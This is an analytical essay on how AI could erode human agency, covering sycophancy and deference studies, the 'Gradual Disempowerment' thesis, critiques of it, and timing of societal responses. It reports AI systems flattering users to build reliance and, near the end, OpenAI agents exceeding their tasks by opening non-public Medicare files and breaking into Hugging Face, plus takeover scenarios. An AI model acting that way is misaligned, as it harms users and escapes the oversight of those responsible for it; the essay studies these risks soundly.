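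This matters for the reliance model, which assumes that a reliance-building message loses some approval. If people like such messages at least as much as plain answers, the approval lost, c, is zero or negative, and the patience threshold disappears. Even a chatbot trained on single conversations would then learn to send them, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did. The ratings don't prove that people like these messages that much, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid one. Experiments that vary only the chatbot's behavior can give better evidence.

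Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people had more confidence in a sycophantic model's ability and integrity. After discussing a conflict with it, they were less willing to make peace with the other person. A friendly tone alone did not affect how they judged the conflict, so the harm seems to come from the agreement, which a chatbot could avoid while still being friendly.

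People may choose flattery even when they have an alternative. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot, and those conversations changed how they approached their close relationships. Given a choice, most preferred a sycophantic chatbot to more balanced ones. They said they chose it because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not for better advice. This suggests that reliance can also grow in a way the model omits. Friends and relatives, who would normally correct a chatbot's bad advice, become less appealing by comparison because they sometimes disagree.

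*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), however, suggests that a company would lose approval by making its chatbot blunter but gain little by making it more flattering. The study compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective version and two sycophantic ones, one mild and one strong. Users were less satisfied with the objective version than with any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary chatbot on satisfaction, trust or respect.

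People's approval of disempowering answers doesn't necessarily carry over into the finished chatbot. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a second AI system that predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model of the kind used to train Claude to select the best. This selection made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. Such training doesn't seem to strongly encourage these answers, but it doesn't correct the problem either.

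### Accepting answers without checking them

People can also defer to a chatbot that doesn't flatter them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own. They distinguish this from offloading, such as when someone uses a calculator for the arithmetic but decides for themselves what to calculate.

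Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. The best-known puzzle of this type says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. These were the results of the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory:

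| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people without a chatbot (77% against 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the later experiments, the pattern persisted under time pressure and when participants received both rewards and feedback on each answer. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

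The 80% figure overstates how much judgement people gave up. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, so some who followed it would have made the same mistake anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage. Deferring also made sense on average. The table implies that people do better on these puzzles with the chatbot than without it if it is right more than about 36% of the time, and a good chatbot is right far more often than that. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

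The effect on confidence is more worrying, because a person who feels surer after a wrong answer has less reason to check the next one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. It isn't clear which features of a chatbot cause such deference. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike chatbots, notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether a humanlike manner contributes to it.

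People also need skill to check an answer, and that skill may fade. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had saved time without the same loss, which the paper attributes to the fact that they left the reasoning to the student. The effect varied with the students' age and with supervision, so having the software doesn't make it inevitable. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) which suggests that even experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera can get worse at diagnosis without AI after repeatedly deferring to it.

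Loss of skill could make reliance hard to reverse even if no adviser tried to build it. A doctor who has become worse at diagnosis has good reason to follow the software more often, which gives her even less practice. A cap on reliance could slow this down if it made her keep practising, but a reset would return her to her own judgement after it had deteriorated.

### People who feel more capable

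Many people who use chatbots every day say they feel more empowered. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025. They collected diaries, interviewed participants and observed them at home and at work. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of being able to shape their own lives.

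In one substantial example, a parent in Singapore who had known nothing about support for his autistic son learned enough to judge whether specialists were worth their fees. In another, an American business owner said that a chatbot had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. If these accounts are accurate, the chatbot increased their agency in both senses used here, because they understood their situations better and then changed them. A fair assessment of reliance has to include such cases as well as the romantic messages that people regretted sending.

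The same business owner's experience shows why errors may not limit reliance. Her chatbot said it would prepare a presentation for investors, repeatedly told her it was nearly finished, and failed ten hours before the meeting. She wrote the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. Other participants also felt that the benefits outweighed the mistakes. This makes Oberman's assumption that reliance doesn't depend on the quality of advice seem less odd, at least for committed users. But Beacock and colleagues recruited only people who used chatbots daily, so their study excluded anyone who had given up after a bad experience.

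Participants themselves had doubts. One man who was pleased with how AI improved his data analysis caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum, and told himself he was getting dumb. The people with the least stable lives reported the largest gains and used chatbots in more sensitive parts of their lives. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment was more likely when users were vulnerable, so the people who benefit most from chatbots may also be the most at risk.

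The study's lead author works at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which has its own chatbot. The findings concern how capable people felt, and Beacock and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that an immediate boost may not become lasting ability. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to well-being. The trials don't refute the participants' reports, because well-being is different from agency and an average can hide people who gained a great deal. But they do mean that the reports can't show whether participants are becoming more capable or only more comfortable relying on help.

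Better measurement would help with this question. Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) developed HumanAgencyBench, which measures how often an AI assistant's behaviour supports human agency. Such tests let researchers compare assistants and give developers a goal besides user approval. But they examine only what the assistant does, and disempowerment also depends on how people use it. Like checks done at launch, they can also miss how a thousand answers, each good on its own, would change one person's habits.

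Grading is also difficult. When Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to rate whether answers were disempowering, its ratings sometimes differed for identical advice because one answer had added a phrase like "but you know best". A developer could improve its score by adding that phrase while users kept following the advice as before. A test would be harder to game if researchers followed people for a year or more and occasionally asked them to make the same kinds of decisions without the assistant.

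## When institutions no longer need people

A hospital could stop needing nurses even if every nurse kept her own judgement. Suppose software takes over most of the work on the wards because rival hospitals have cut their costs that way. A nurse who is replaced loses her wage, her power to strike and her say in how the wards run, even though nobody has deceived or flattered her and she still knows what she wants from her working life. This is the collective side of premise 3, in which competition spreads the arrangement whatever any one person thinks of it.

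Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues gave a detailed account of this process in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared in January 2025. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
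3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If the failures build up together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

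The argument rests mainly on the influence people have without trying. A government that treats its people badly enough runs short of taxes, soldiers and clerks, whether or not it holds elections. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this protection because nobody has seen a society without it. They don't claim it makes societies just. States have seized property and committed genocide while depending entirely on people, but that dependence limited how long they could ignore basic human needs.

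### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' gross domestic product (GDP). About 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that has barely changed in more than a century. Most of the economy therefore involves people as both consumers and workers. A nurse can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she has money to spend because her own work is useful to someone. Strikes and boycotts work because companies need both workers and customers.

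Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complicated ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know what to calculate. If AI can do that part too, displaced workers may have no other work to move to. Most people would then lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

Several pressures push companies to replace people with software. A company whose managers check every decision may be slower than a rival that lets software decide. Training a person takes years, whereas copying software takes only computing power. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that have few equivalents for machines. Expecting the change can speed it up. A student who thinks software will soon read X-rays has less reason to train as a radiologist, and a hospital has less reason to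 pay for her training. The resulting shortage of radiologists makes the software more necessary.

Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. If the projection is right, rising wages would not mean that workers are safe.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas, customs and stories that compete to spread. Useful ones, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, often spread because they help the people who adopt them. Harmful ones spread too, but communities that followed a ruinous belief far enough tended to fail and stop passing it on. If machines write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could survive even if it doesn't help its human followers or has none.

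Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, then adopted the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues note that the harm was small. People did most of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating. The case therefore shows that a machine-made character can persist in machines, but not that it can do so without a human audience.

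### States

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A change in where tax revenue comes from could weaken citizens. Suppose taxes on wages and consumer spending bring in 80 of every 100 pounds a government collects. A general strike that halved this revenue would cost the government 40 pounds. If taxes on AI companies that trade mainly with one another came to supply 90 of the 100, the same strike would cost it only 5. Citizens would still have the right to strike, but striking would put only an eighth as much financial pressure on the government.

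Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In August 1991, during an attempted coup in Moscow, an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within days. A government with automated weapons and surveillance would have fewer people to persuade. Kulveit and colleagues add that such a government might predict unrest and stop it before a crowd gathered.

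The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state can ignore most of its citizens while paying elites and the army to stay loyal. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same parallel to argue that governments should pass a tax on AI before they lose their incentive to look after people. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many Saudis live comfortably under a king they cannot vote out, so their country is a better example of people losing influence without losing their income.

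### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues call that kind of loss relative disempowerment. People stay prosperous or become richer, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is growing.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on dividends or state payments, but machines make most economic decisions | Machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become unaffordable |
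| Culture | Human art flourishes but has little effect on the wider culture | Harmful ideologies spread among machines and no longer need human followers |
| State | People still vote, but politicians depend on AI to write and interpret the law | The state manages its citizens as a threat or an inconvenience |

As a cultural example, they point to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries around them.

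Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another carries risks. If people lose their wages, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but this moves the burden onto the state just as its own reasons to serve people are weakening. Citizens who once funded the government would now depend on it, which would give it power over them. Giving the state power to protect culture from AI carries a similar risk, because it lets officials decide what people may say. One system's influence on another can also be harmful, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes.

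These examples show that one system can corrupt another, but not that it usually will. Governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and smoking in public places, using the same connections between politics, culture and business. But those governments answered to voters and needed them, and the argument is about what happens when governments no longer need their voters.

### Earlier versions of the argument

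The AI researcher Paul Christiano published an influential forerunner, *What failure looks like*, in 2019. He argued that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly and badly for goals they can't. For example, a police force could learn to reduce reported crimes by discouraging complaints. In his scenario, people notice such failures for a while and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complicated, machines take over that job too, and they are also optimized for a measurable target. Investors may still own profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into thinking they are changing the world. His argument extends premise 2 from one user's feed to whole institutions.

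Christiano added a more violent possibility, in which training favours systems that seek influence because scoring well in training helps them gain it. One day military leaders might give an order and find that nobody carries it out. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that relative disempowerment, in which people have only partly lost control, would last. He argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and undo things like feeds that manipulate users for clicks, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano had already conceded that the period in between might be brief.

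In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described a "production web" of automated companies. They prefer to trade with one another because people slow them down, until they form a closed loop that needs no human workers or customers. Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* soon afterwards and noted that Critch's story was similar. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh instead describes harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulating until a shock causes society to collapse. People would notice such a collapse, whereas the institutions Kulveit and colleagues describe might appear to work better than before.

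### Does competition force people to hand over decisions?

Competition gives companies a strong reason to use AI wherever it is cheaper or better, but often it is neither. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* points out that companies need expensive customisation to fit a general model to their own work. A small hospital might spend more on adapting a scheduling system to its wards than the system would save. Such costs slow adoption, though they may fall as AI gets better at doing the customisation.

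A company can also use AI for most of its work without letting the AI set the company's aims. Competition pushes the company to produce good results cheaply, which gives it a reason to give up human control only if that control makes the results worse or more expensive. In that case, a rule that binds every competitor can remove the disadvantage. For example, large airliners must carry two pilots, so no airline can undercut the others by flying with one.

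Rules like this are harder to make between countries. Kulveit and colleagues fear that states which limit AI will fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the countries where people have the least influence. They cite the political scientist Morgan MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Chin and colleagues add that humanity has no central authority or agreed goals, so it can gradually lose control through many local decisions to delegate, even when each decision is sensible, as is often the case.

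Keeping a person in every position might not help either. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the AI had distorted the human members' judgement. The economy would then produce more and more work that fits human values poorly, even though people had signed off on all of it. They found severe cases in well under 1% of conversations, which does not suggest that this is happening widely.

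On balance, competition will probably lead companies to use AI for much of their work, but it makes them hand over authority only where human control puts them at a disadvantage and no common rule protects it. Human control looks most at risk in finance and war, because speed matters so much in both.

### Would ownership and votes be enough?

People who no longer worked could still own shares in the companies that replaced them, directly or through pension and state funds. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people rich but doubt that it would keep them influential. They cite Beren Millidge, who compares such owners to England's landed aristocrats. The aristocrats were in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began, but lost power to entrepreneurs, who used new kinds of capital better. The comparison is fair but leaves out that the aristocrats took generations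 to lose their position, that many stayed rich, and that they lost it to other people. Widely held shares could also give ordinary people more economic power than most of them have now.

Elections can protect people who do no paid work, though they may not if elected officials no longer decide anything. Pensioners in rich democracies supply little labour but often win generous treatment because they vote. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* could answer that pensioners live among workers, officials and soldiers who have parents and expect to grow old. Nobody knows whether voting would protect people as well if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position.

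The evidence from oil states is mixed too. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that resource wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that people can keep their influence if they secure it in institutions beforehand. But Norway still needs its people to run its hospitals and army, so its experience does not show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

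Institutions would therefore not necessarily neglect people once they stopped needing them, because habit, law and sympathy also hold institutions to their purposes. But needing people is one of the few protections that works when rulers have no sympathy, and it would be reckless to assume that the others could replace it.

### Slow adoption under human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change society as profoundly as electricity did, but gradually and with people in charge. They made this case in a widely read 2025 essay and restated it that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a more capable model affects society only when people use it, and that putting it to use takes many steps. In a presentation of the same name, Narayanan divides this process into four stages: researchers invent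 a method, companies build products with it, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws adapt.

Each stage has its own delays. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nearly a year after chatbots with a slower "thinking" mode came out, hardly anyone was using it. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite its obvious drawbacks. The delays also give people chances to intervene. A hospital's managers can refuse a system, its insurers can demand checks, and a regulator can forbid some uses. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI without first making it share human values, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

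Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against a sudden takeover than against gradual disempowerment, since an institution can slowly hand over all its decisions without any sudden jump in what AI can do. The essay *AI is not normal technology* similarly objects that a gradual start does not prove AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that they are recommending how to treat AI as much as predicting what it will do. That makes their position more reasonable but less reassuring. The many chances to intervene protect people only if people use them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that each company and state will have reasons not to.

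Events in 2026 have supported both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The British experiments in which AI out-argued debate champions do not refute this, because agreeing with a policy or giving a few pence to charity isn't against anyone's interests in the sense they meant, but they make the prediction look less likely to hold. The July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents is harder to reconcile with their view, because it shows that even a leading developer can fail to control its own systems. But the AI debater's lead disappeared when researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on outside limits of this kind, and these required no change to the model's knowledge or goals.

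Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so a better model is not evidence against their view. Evidence that institutions were giving up decisions they could not take back would count against it.

### Using AI and giving it authority

Most available figures measure AI use. In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share of American companies using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that lets software approve loans, so the figure shows little about whether people or software make the decisions.

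AI developers are further along, but the figures come from companies that sell the tools they are measuring and have an interest in showing that the tools do real work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that businesses that had built Claude into their own software handed over whole tasks in 77% of the uses it sampled, compared with about half for people using the chatbot. Use of AI has grown since these figures were published.

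These figures don't measure how much authority has passed from people to software. An engineer who reviews a program, understands it and can reject it has delegated only the writing of the code. If programs arrive faster than she can read them and she approves them because they usually work, she has begun to hand over authority as well. The share of code that AI writes may be the same in both cases. Better evidence would be how often reviewers reject the software's work, whether anyone checks what it was asked to achieve, and whether the company could still do the job with the system switched off.

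The broadest indicator is labour's share of the economy, which has been stable for a century but should fall if machines replace people on the scale Kulveit and colleagues fear. A fall would still be ambiguous, since the income could go to human shareholders without machines gaining any influence. It could also come late, because people can keep their salaries for some time after their decisions have become a formality.

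### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts leave out society's reactions. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that both contain only positive feedback, in which each change makes the next one more likely. They have no equivalent of a thermostat, which turns the heating off when a room gets too warm. In his view, people who lose jobs or freedoms will form movements, change their votes and sometimes riot.

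Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very powerful AI provokes a reaction large enough to redirect the technology. He describes several ways this could happen. People act on what they believe is coming, as when customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail ruin it by withdrawing their money. Psychologists also find that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom often try to win it back, a response called reactance. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, facing a movement of people it has harmed. Reactions will also differ between the European Union, China and the United States because their laws and institutions are very different.

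His criticism of the smooth slide is convincing, but he somewhat overstates what his opponents leave out. Christiano's 2019 account already includes populist campaigns for reform and states that try to slow down. He expects the campaigns to be badly aimed, because people will sense that something is wrong without knowing what, and the cautious states to fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues also ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies which profit from replacing people will spend part of the profit on changing laws and opinions, which brings them more profit to spend. Meanwhile, AI may give governments more influence over what citizens believe and make protest easier to prevent. They do expect conflict, but they think people will have less and less power in it.

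History supports part of each view. One of Jedlička's main examples is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. They lost, and resistance alone doesn't preserve influence. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios could not yet make films without them. If that is why they won, resistance works best while institutions still need the people resisting, and it becomes less effective as the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe declines.

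Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that events might follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest breaks out. Neither side offers probabilities that anyone could check. His argument suggests that a uniform, worldwide loss is less likely, since a few large countries with different institutions would be enough to break the pattern, but it is less reassuring for people in a country where the resistance fails.

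### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track human influence directly. In the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. In culture, they would measure what share of the most popular material people make, and how many close relationships people have with machines. In politics, they suggest tracking whether votes still change outcomes and how complex laws are, as a sign of whether citizens can still understand them. They also want early warnings of influence passing from one system to another, such as through AI's role in lobbying.

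Some of these measures would be hard to interpret. Laws were growing longer well before AI, and a company could report that a human made every decision even if that person only clicked "approve". Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers do not yet know how to tell helpful support from harmful replacement, or where the critical thresholds are.

Kulveit and colleagues' proposals for limiting AI's influence include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on what AI systems may own, and progressive taxes on AI revenue to support people and pay for their participation in important sectors. These measures give up some of the wealth AI could produce, and the more wealth they give up, the more companies and countries gain by evading them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard them mostly as stopgaps. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI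 Governance*, Sahoo (2026) goes further, proposing that people be required to deliberate over some major decisions even when a machine would decide better, because institutions that stop deliberating lose the ability to do so.

Other proposals would strengthen people's influence over institutions. They include faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws and official decisions that people can understand without a machine's help, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests and keep up with the systems they deal with. A delegate would help only if it represented the person faithfully, and that person would be relying on one more machine for protection from the others. Kulveit and colleagues say that more democracy isn't a complete answer either, because a state that follows its citizens' opinions more closely is also more easily influenced by whatever shapes those opinions.

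"Gradual Disempowerment" says that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process it describes. It also argues that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because an economy or a state can drift away from what people want even when every system in it follows its instructions correctly.

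## Recognising the danger in time

A plan for keeping institutions under human influence would fail if people started it too late. According to premise 4 they will recognise the danger late, but that matters only in relation to how long the remedy takes and how long the harm stays reversible. The condition for success is:

time to recognise + time to respond < time to irreversibility

The time available to respond to a danger is counted from when the danger begins. Responding includes everything from the first alarm to a working remedy, such as persuading sceptics, passing a law and enforcing it. The timing problem is the difficulty of recognising the danger and completing the response in time.

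A driver can face the same problem. At 108 kilometres an hour, her car covers 30 metres a second. If she takes 1.5 seconds to see a wall and press the brake, the car travels 45 metres before it starts to slow and another 64 metres under hard braking, or 109 metres in all. If fog hides the wall until it is 100 metres away, she will hit it, even though her brakes work and the car is still undamaged when the wall comes into view. Better fog lights, better brakes or a lower speed would each prevent the crash.

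### Machines that outrun their overseers

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that although people might eventually understand any machine they build, they may not understand it before it has finished its task. Their criticism may then be correct but too late, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop it. This can happen with a machine that is faster than people, even if it is no more intelligent. Wiener was responding to a popular belief that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers hadn't put in, and that people could therefore always step in and change what it did. As a counterexample, he cited a checkers program that could beat the person who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

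His second example was a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time in those months, but he didn't know he needed to. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients have sound muscles but can't stand up because they no longer sense their body's position.

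A sensible owner would count his stock every week. That is a fair objection to the example, but it supports Wiener's diagnosis, because the owner would be fixing the flow of information without changing the switch. Where information can't arrive in time, Wiener thought people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they want.

He added that the trouble arises whenever two controllers work at very different speeds, whichever is faster. People also struggle to steer processes much slower than themselves, such as political history or the development of science, in which 50 years are like a day in a person's life. Gradual disempowerment would be such a process. A nurse might see her ward lose two posts in a year without noticing that hospitals had needed fewer people every year of her career. A slow loss gives people more time to respond but makes the danger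 harder to recognise.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, whose members thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

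Social media feeds followed much the same pattern. When Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, a few engineers could have chosen a different way to rank posts, but nobody had evidence of how ranking affected people. By 2020, when researchers were running large experiments, publishers, advertisers and political campaigns had built their work around the feed.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions they could cheaply correct, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. They should prefer options that leave alternatives open and make mistakes show quickly and do little harm, and they should keep looking for signs that they were wrong. A hospital buying scheduling software could, for example, sign a short contract, keep its records in a format that rival products can read, and have a few people draw up some rotas by hand. These precautions cost money every year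 and may never prove necessary. They lengthen the time before a mistake becomes permanent, but do little to help anyone recognise a danger sooner.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes what may happen without such precautions. AI systems begin by writing emails and doing office work, and eventually run supply chains too complicated for people to manage. Competition and people's fading skills make each step hard to reverse, until shutting down AI, like shutting down a power grid, would cause immense harm.

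Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "irreversible entanglement", but their argument only shows that disentangling would be very expensive. Societies have removed deeply embedded technologies before. Companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and doctors were warning about it within two years. Refineries and engines had to change, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The removal took almost a century, and the people lead poisoned in the meantime did not regain their health. Replacing an AI system might also require skills that people had forgotten because they relied on it, which was not a problem with leaded petrol.

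### How long a response takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, with no special rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators wrote rules for such models while they were already negotiating the rest of the law. The Commission's powers to enforce those rules began in August 2026, more than five years after the original proposal.

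According to Business Standard, a United Nations scientific panel on AI estimated in July 2026 that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months. The table shows how much anything would grow at those rates while a legislature worked:

| Arithmetic only: length of the process | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 64-fold | about 11-fold |
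| 5 years and 3 months | about 55,000-fold | about 512-fold |

The figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody knows how long the growth will continue, and a system that can do tasks 64 times as complex is not 64 times as dangerous. Still, the table shows why a law that describes particular abilities may be out of date before it takes effect. A law that assigns duties, such as reporting accidents or keeping a process under human control, should stay useful for longer.

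New legislation is also the slowest kind of response. Courts can apply existing laws, and a regulator that already has the necessary powers can act within weeks. UN India's *AI explained* reports the panel's warning that the window for effective global governance is still open but may not stay open for long. The warning is hard to use because it could mean two years or fifteen, and the choice between a careful law and an emergency measure depends on how much time is left.

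### When the danger affects the judgement needed to see it

A pilot whose cabin slowly loses air may feel relaxed or even cheerful while becoming unable to fly. Lack of oxygen impairs the judgement she would need to notice it. Airlines therefore rely on alarms that measure cabin pressure rather than on how pilots feel.

Feeds and chatbots might affect their users in a similar way. Sharma and colleagues found users who liked conversations that seemed to have misled them, and Shaw and Nave found that people grew more confident with an unreliable chatbot. Both results concern individuals who didn't notice a problem, and don't show that a whole society would fail to notice one.

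Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies how AI may develop, extended the worry to society in *Persuasion Tools* (2020). He expected better versions of several existing tools, including software that tests messages on an audience, feeds that choose people's news, and chatbots trained to hold attention or to persuade. He thought that progress would probably be gradual, that defences would improve too, and that public reasoning would decline only modestly overall. But he argued that even a modest decline matters, because a society that reasons less well is worse at noticing and solving every problem, including those that AI causes.

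The experiments on feeds and persuasive chatbots fit this modest version of the argument. The pilot's alarm also suggests an answer to it. An experiment with a comparison group can detect a change that none of its participants could feel, as Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X did. Recognising the danger then depends on researchers, journalists and courts that can make their own measurements, and on people who will listen to them. This safeguard would be weak if the public learned about the researchers' findings mainly by asking the products under study.

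### The point of no return

In the post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argued that people trying to prevent a takeover should care most about the day they lose the ability to change course significantly. This point of no return might come years before anything that looks like a takeover. The driver passes her point of no return 64 metres from the wall, when even instant braking would no longer stop the car in time.

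He gave three examples. In the first, a dangerous system is still safely contained, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe, and there isn't enough time to persuade others who are about to build their own. In the second, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks attempts to slow down or keep them out of positions of power. In the third, persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

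The second and third examples don't require a superhuman machine, so they fit the slower argument in the five premises. In both, the economy could be booming and elections could happen on schedule. But neither is clearly irreversible. Political opposition can collapse after a scandal, and very divided countries have sometimes recovered.

Influence is also unlikely to disappear on a single day. Kokotajlo accepts that the loss might take several years and may already have begun. Institutions may find it more useful to look for many small points of no return, such as when the last person at a hospital who can draw up a rota retires, or when a city's only local newspaper closes. People can see such events coming, and preventing them is easier than undoing them.

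The idea is easy to abuse because if no visible disaster marks the point of no return, anyone can claim at any time that it is close. Such a claim deserves attention when the person making it names the option about to disappear and explains why people couldn't get it back later.

### Two breaches in 2026

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI went beyond their tasks during internal tests. In one, an agent researching public spending on medicine opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the other, a large group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The dates in the table come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents released to Australia's parliament, and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road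 ahead* (2026).

| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| First known warning signs at OpenAI | None reported | Late May |
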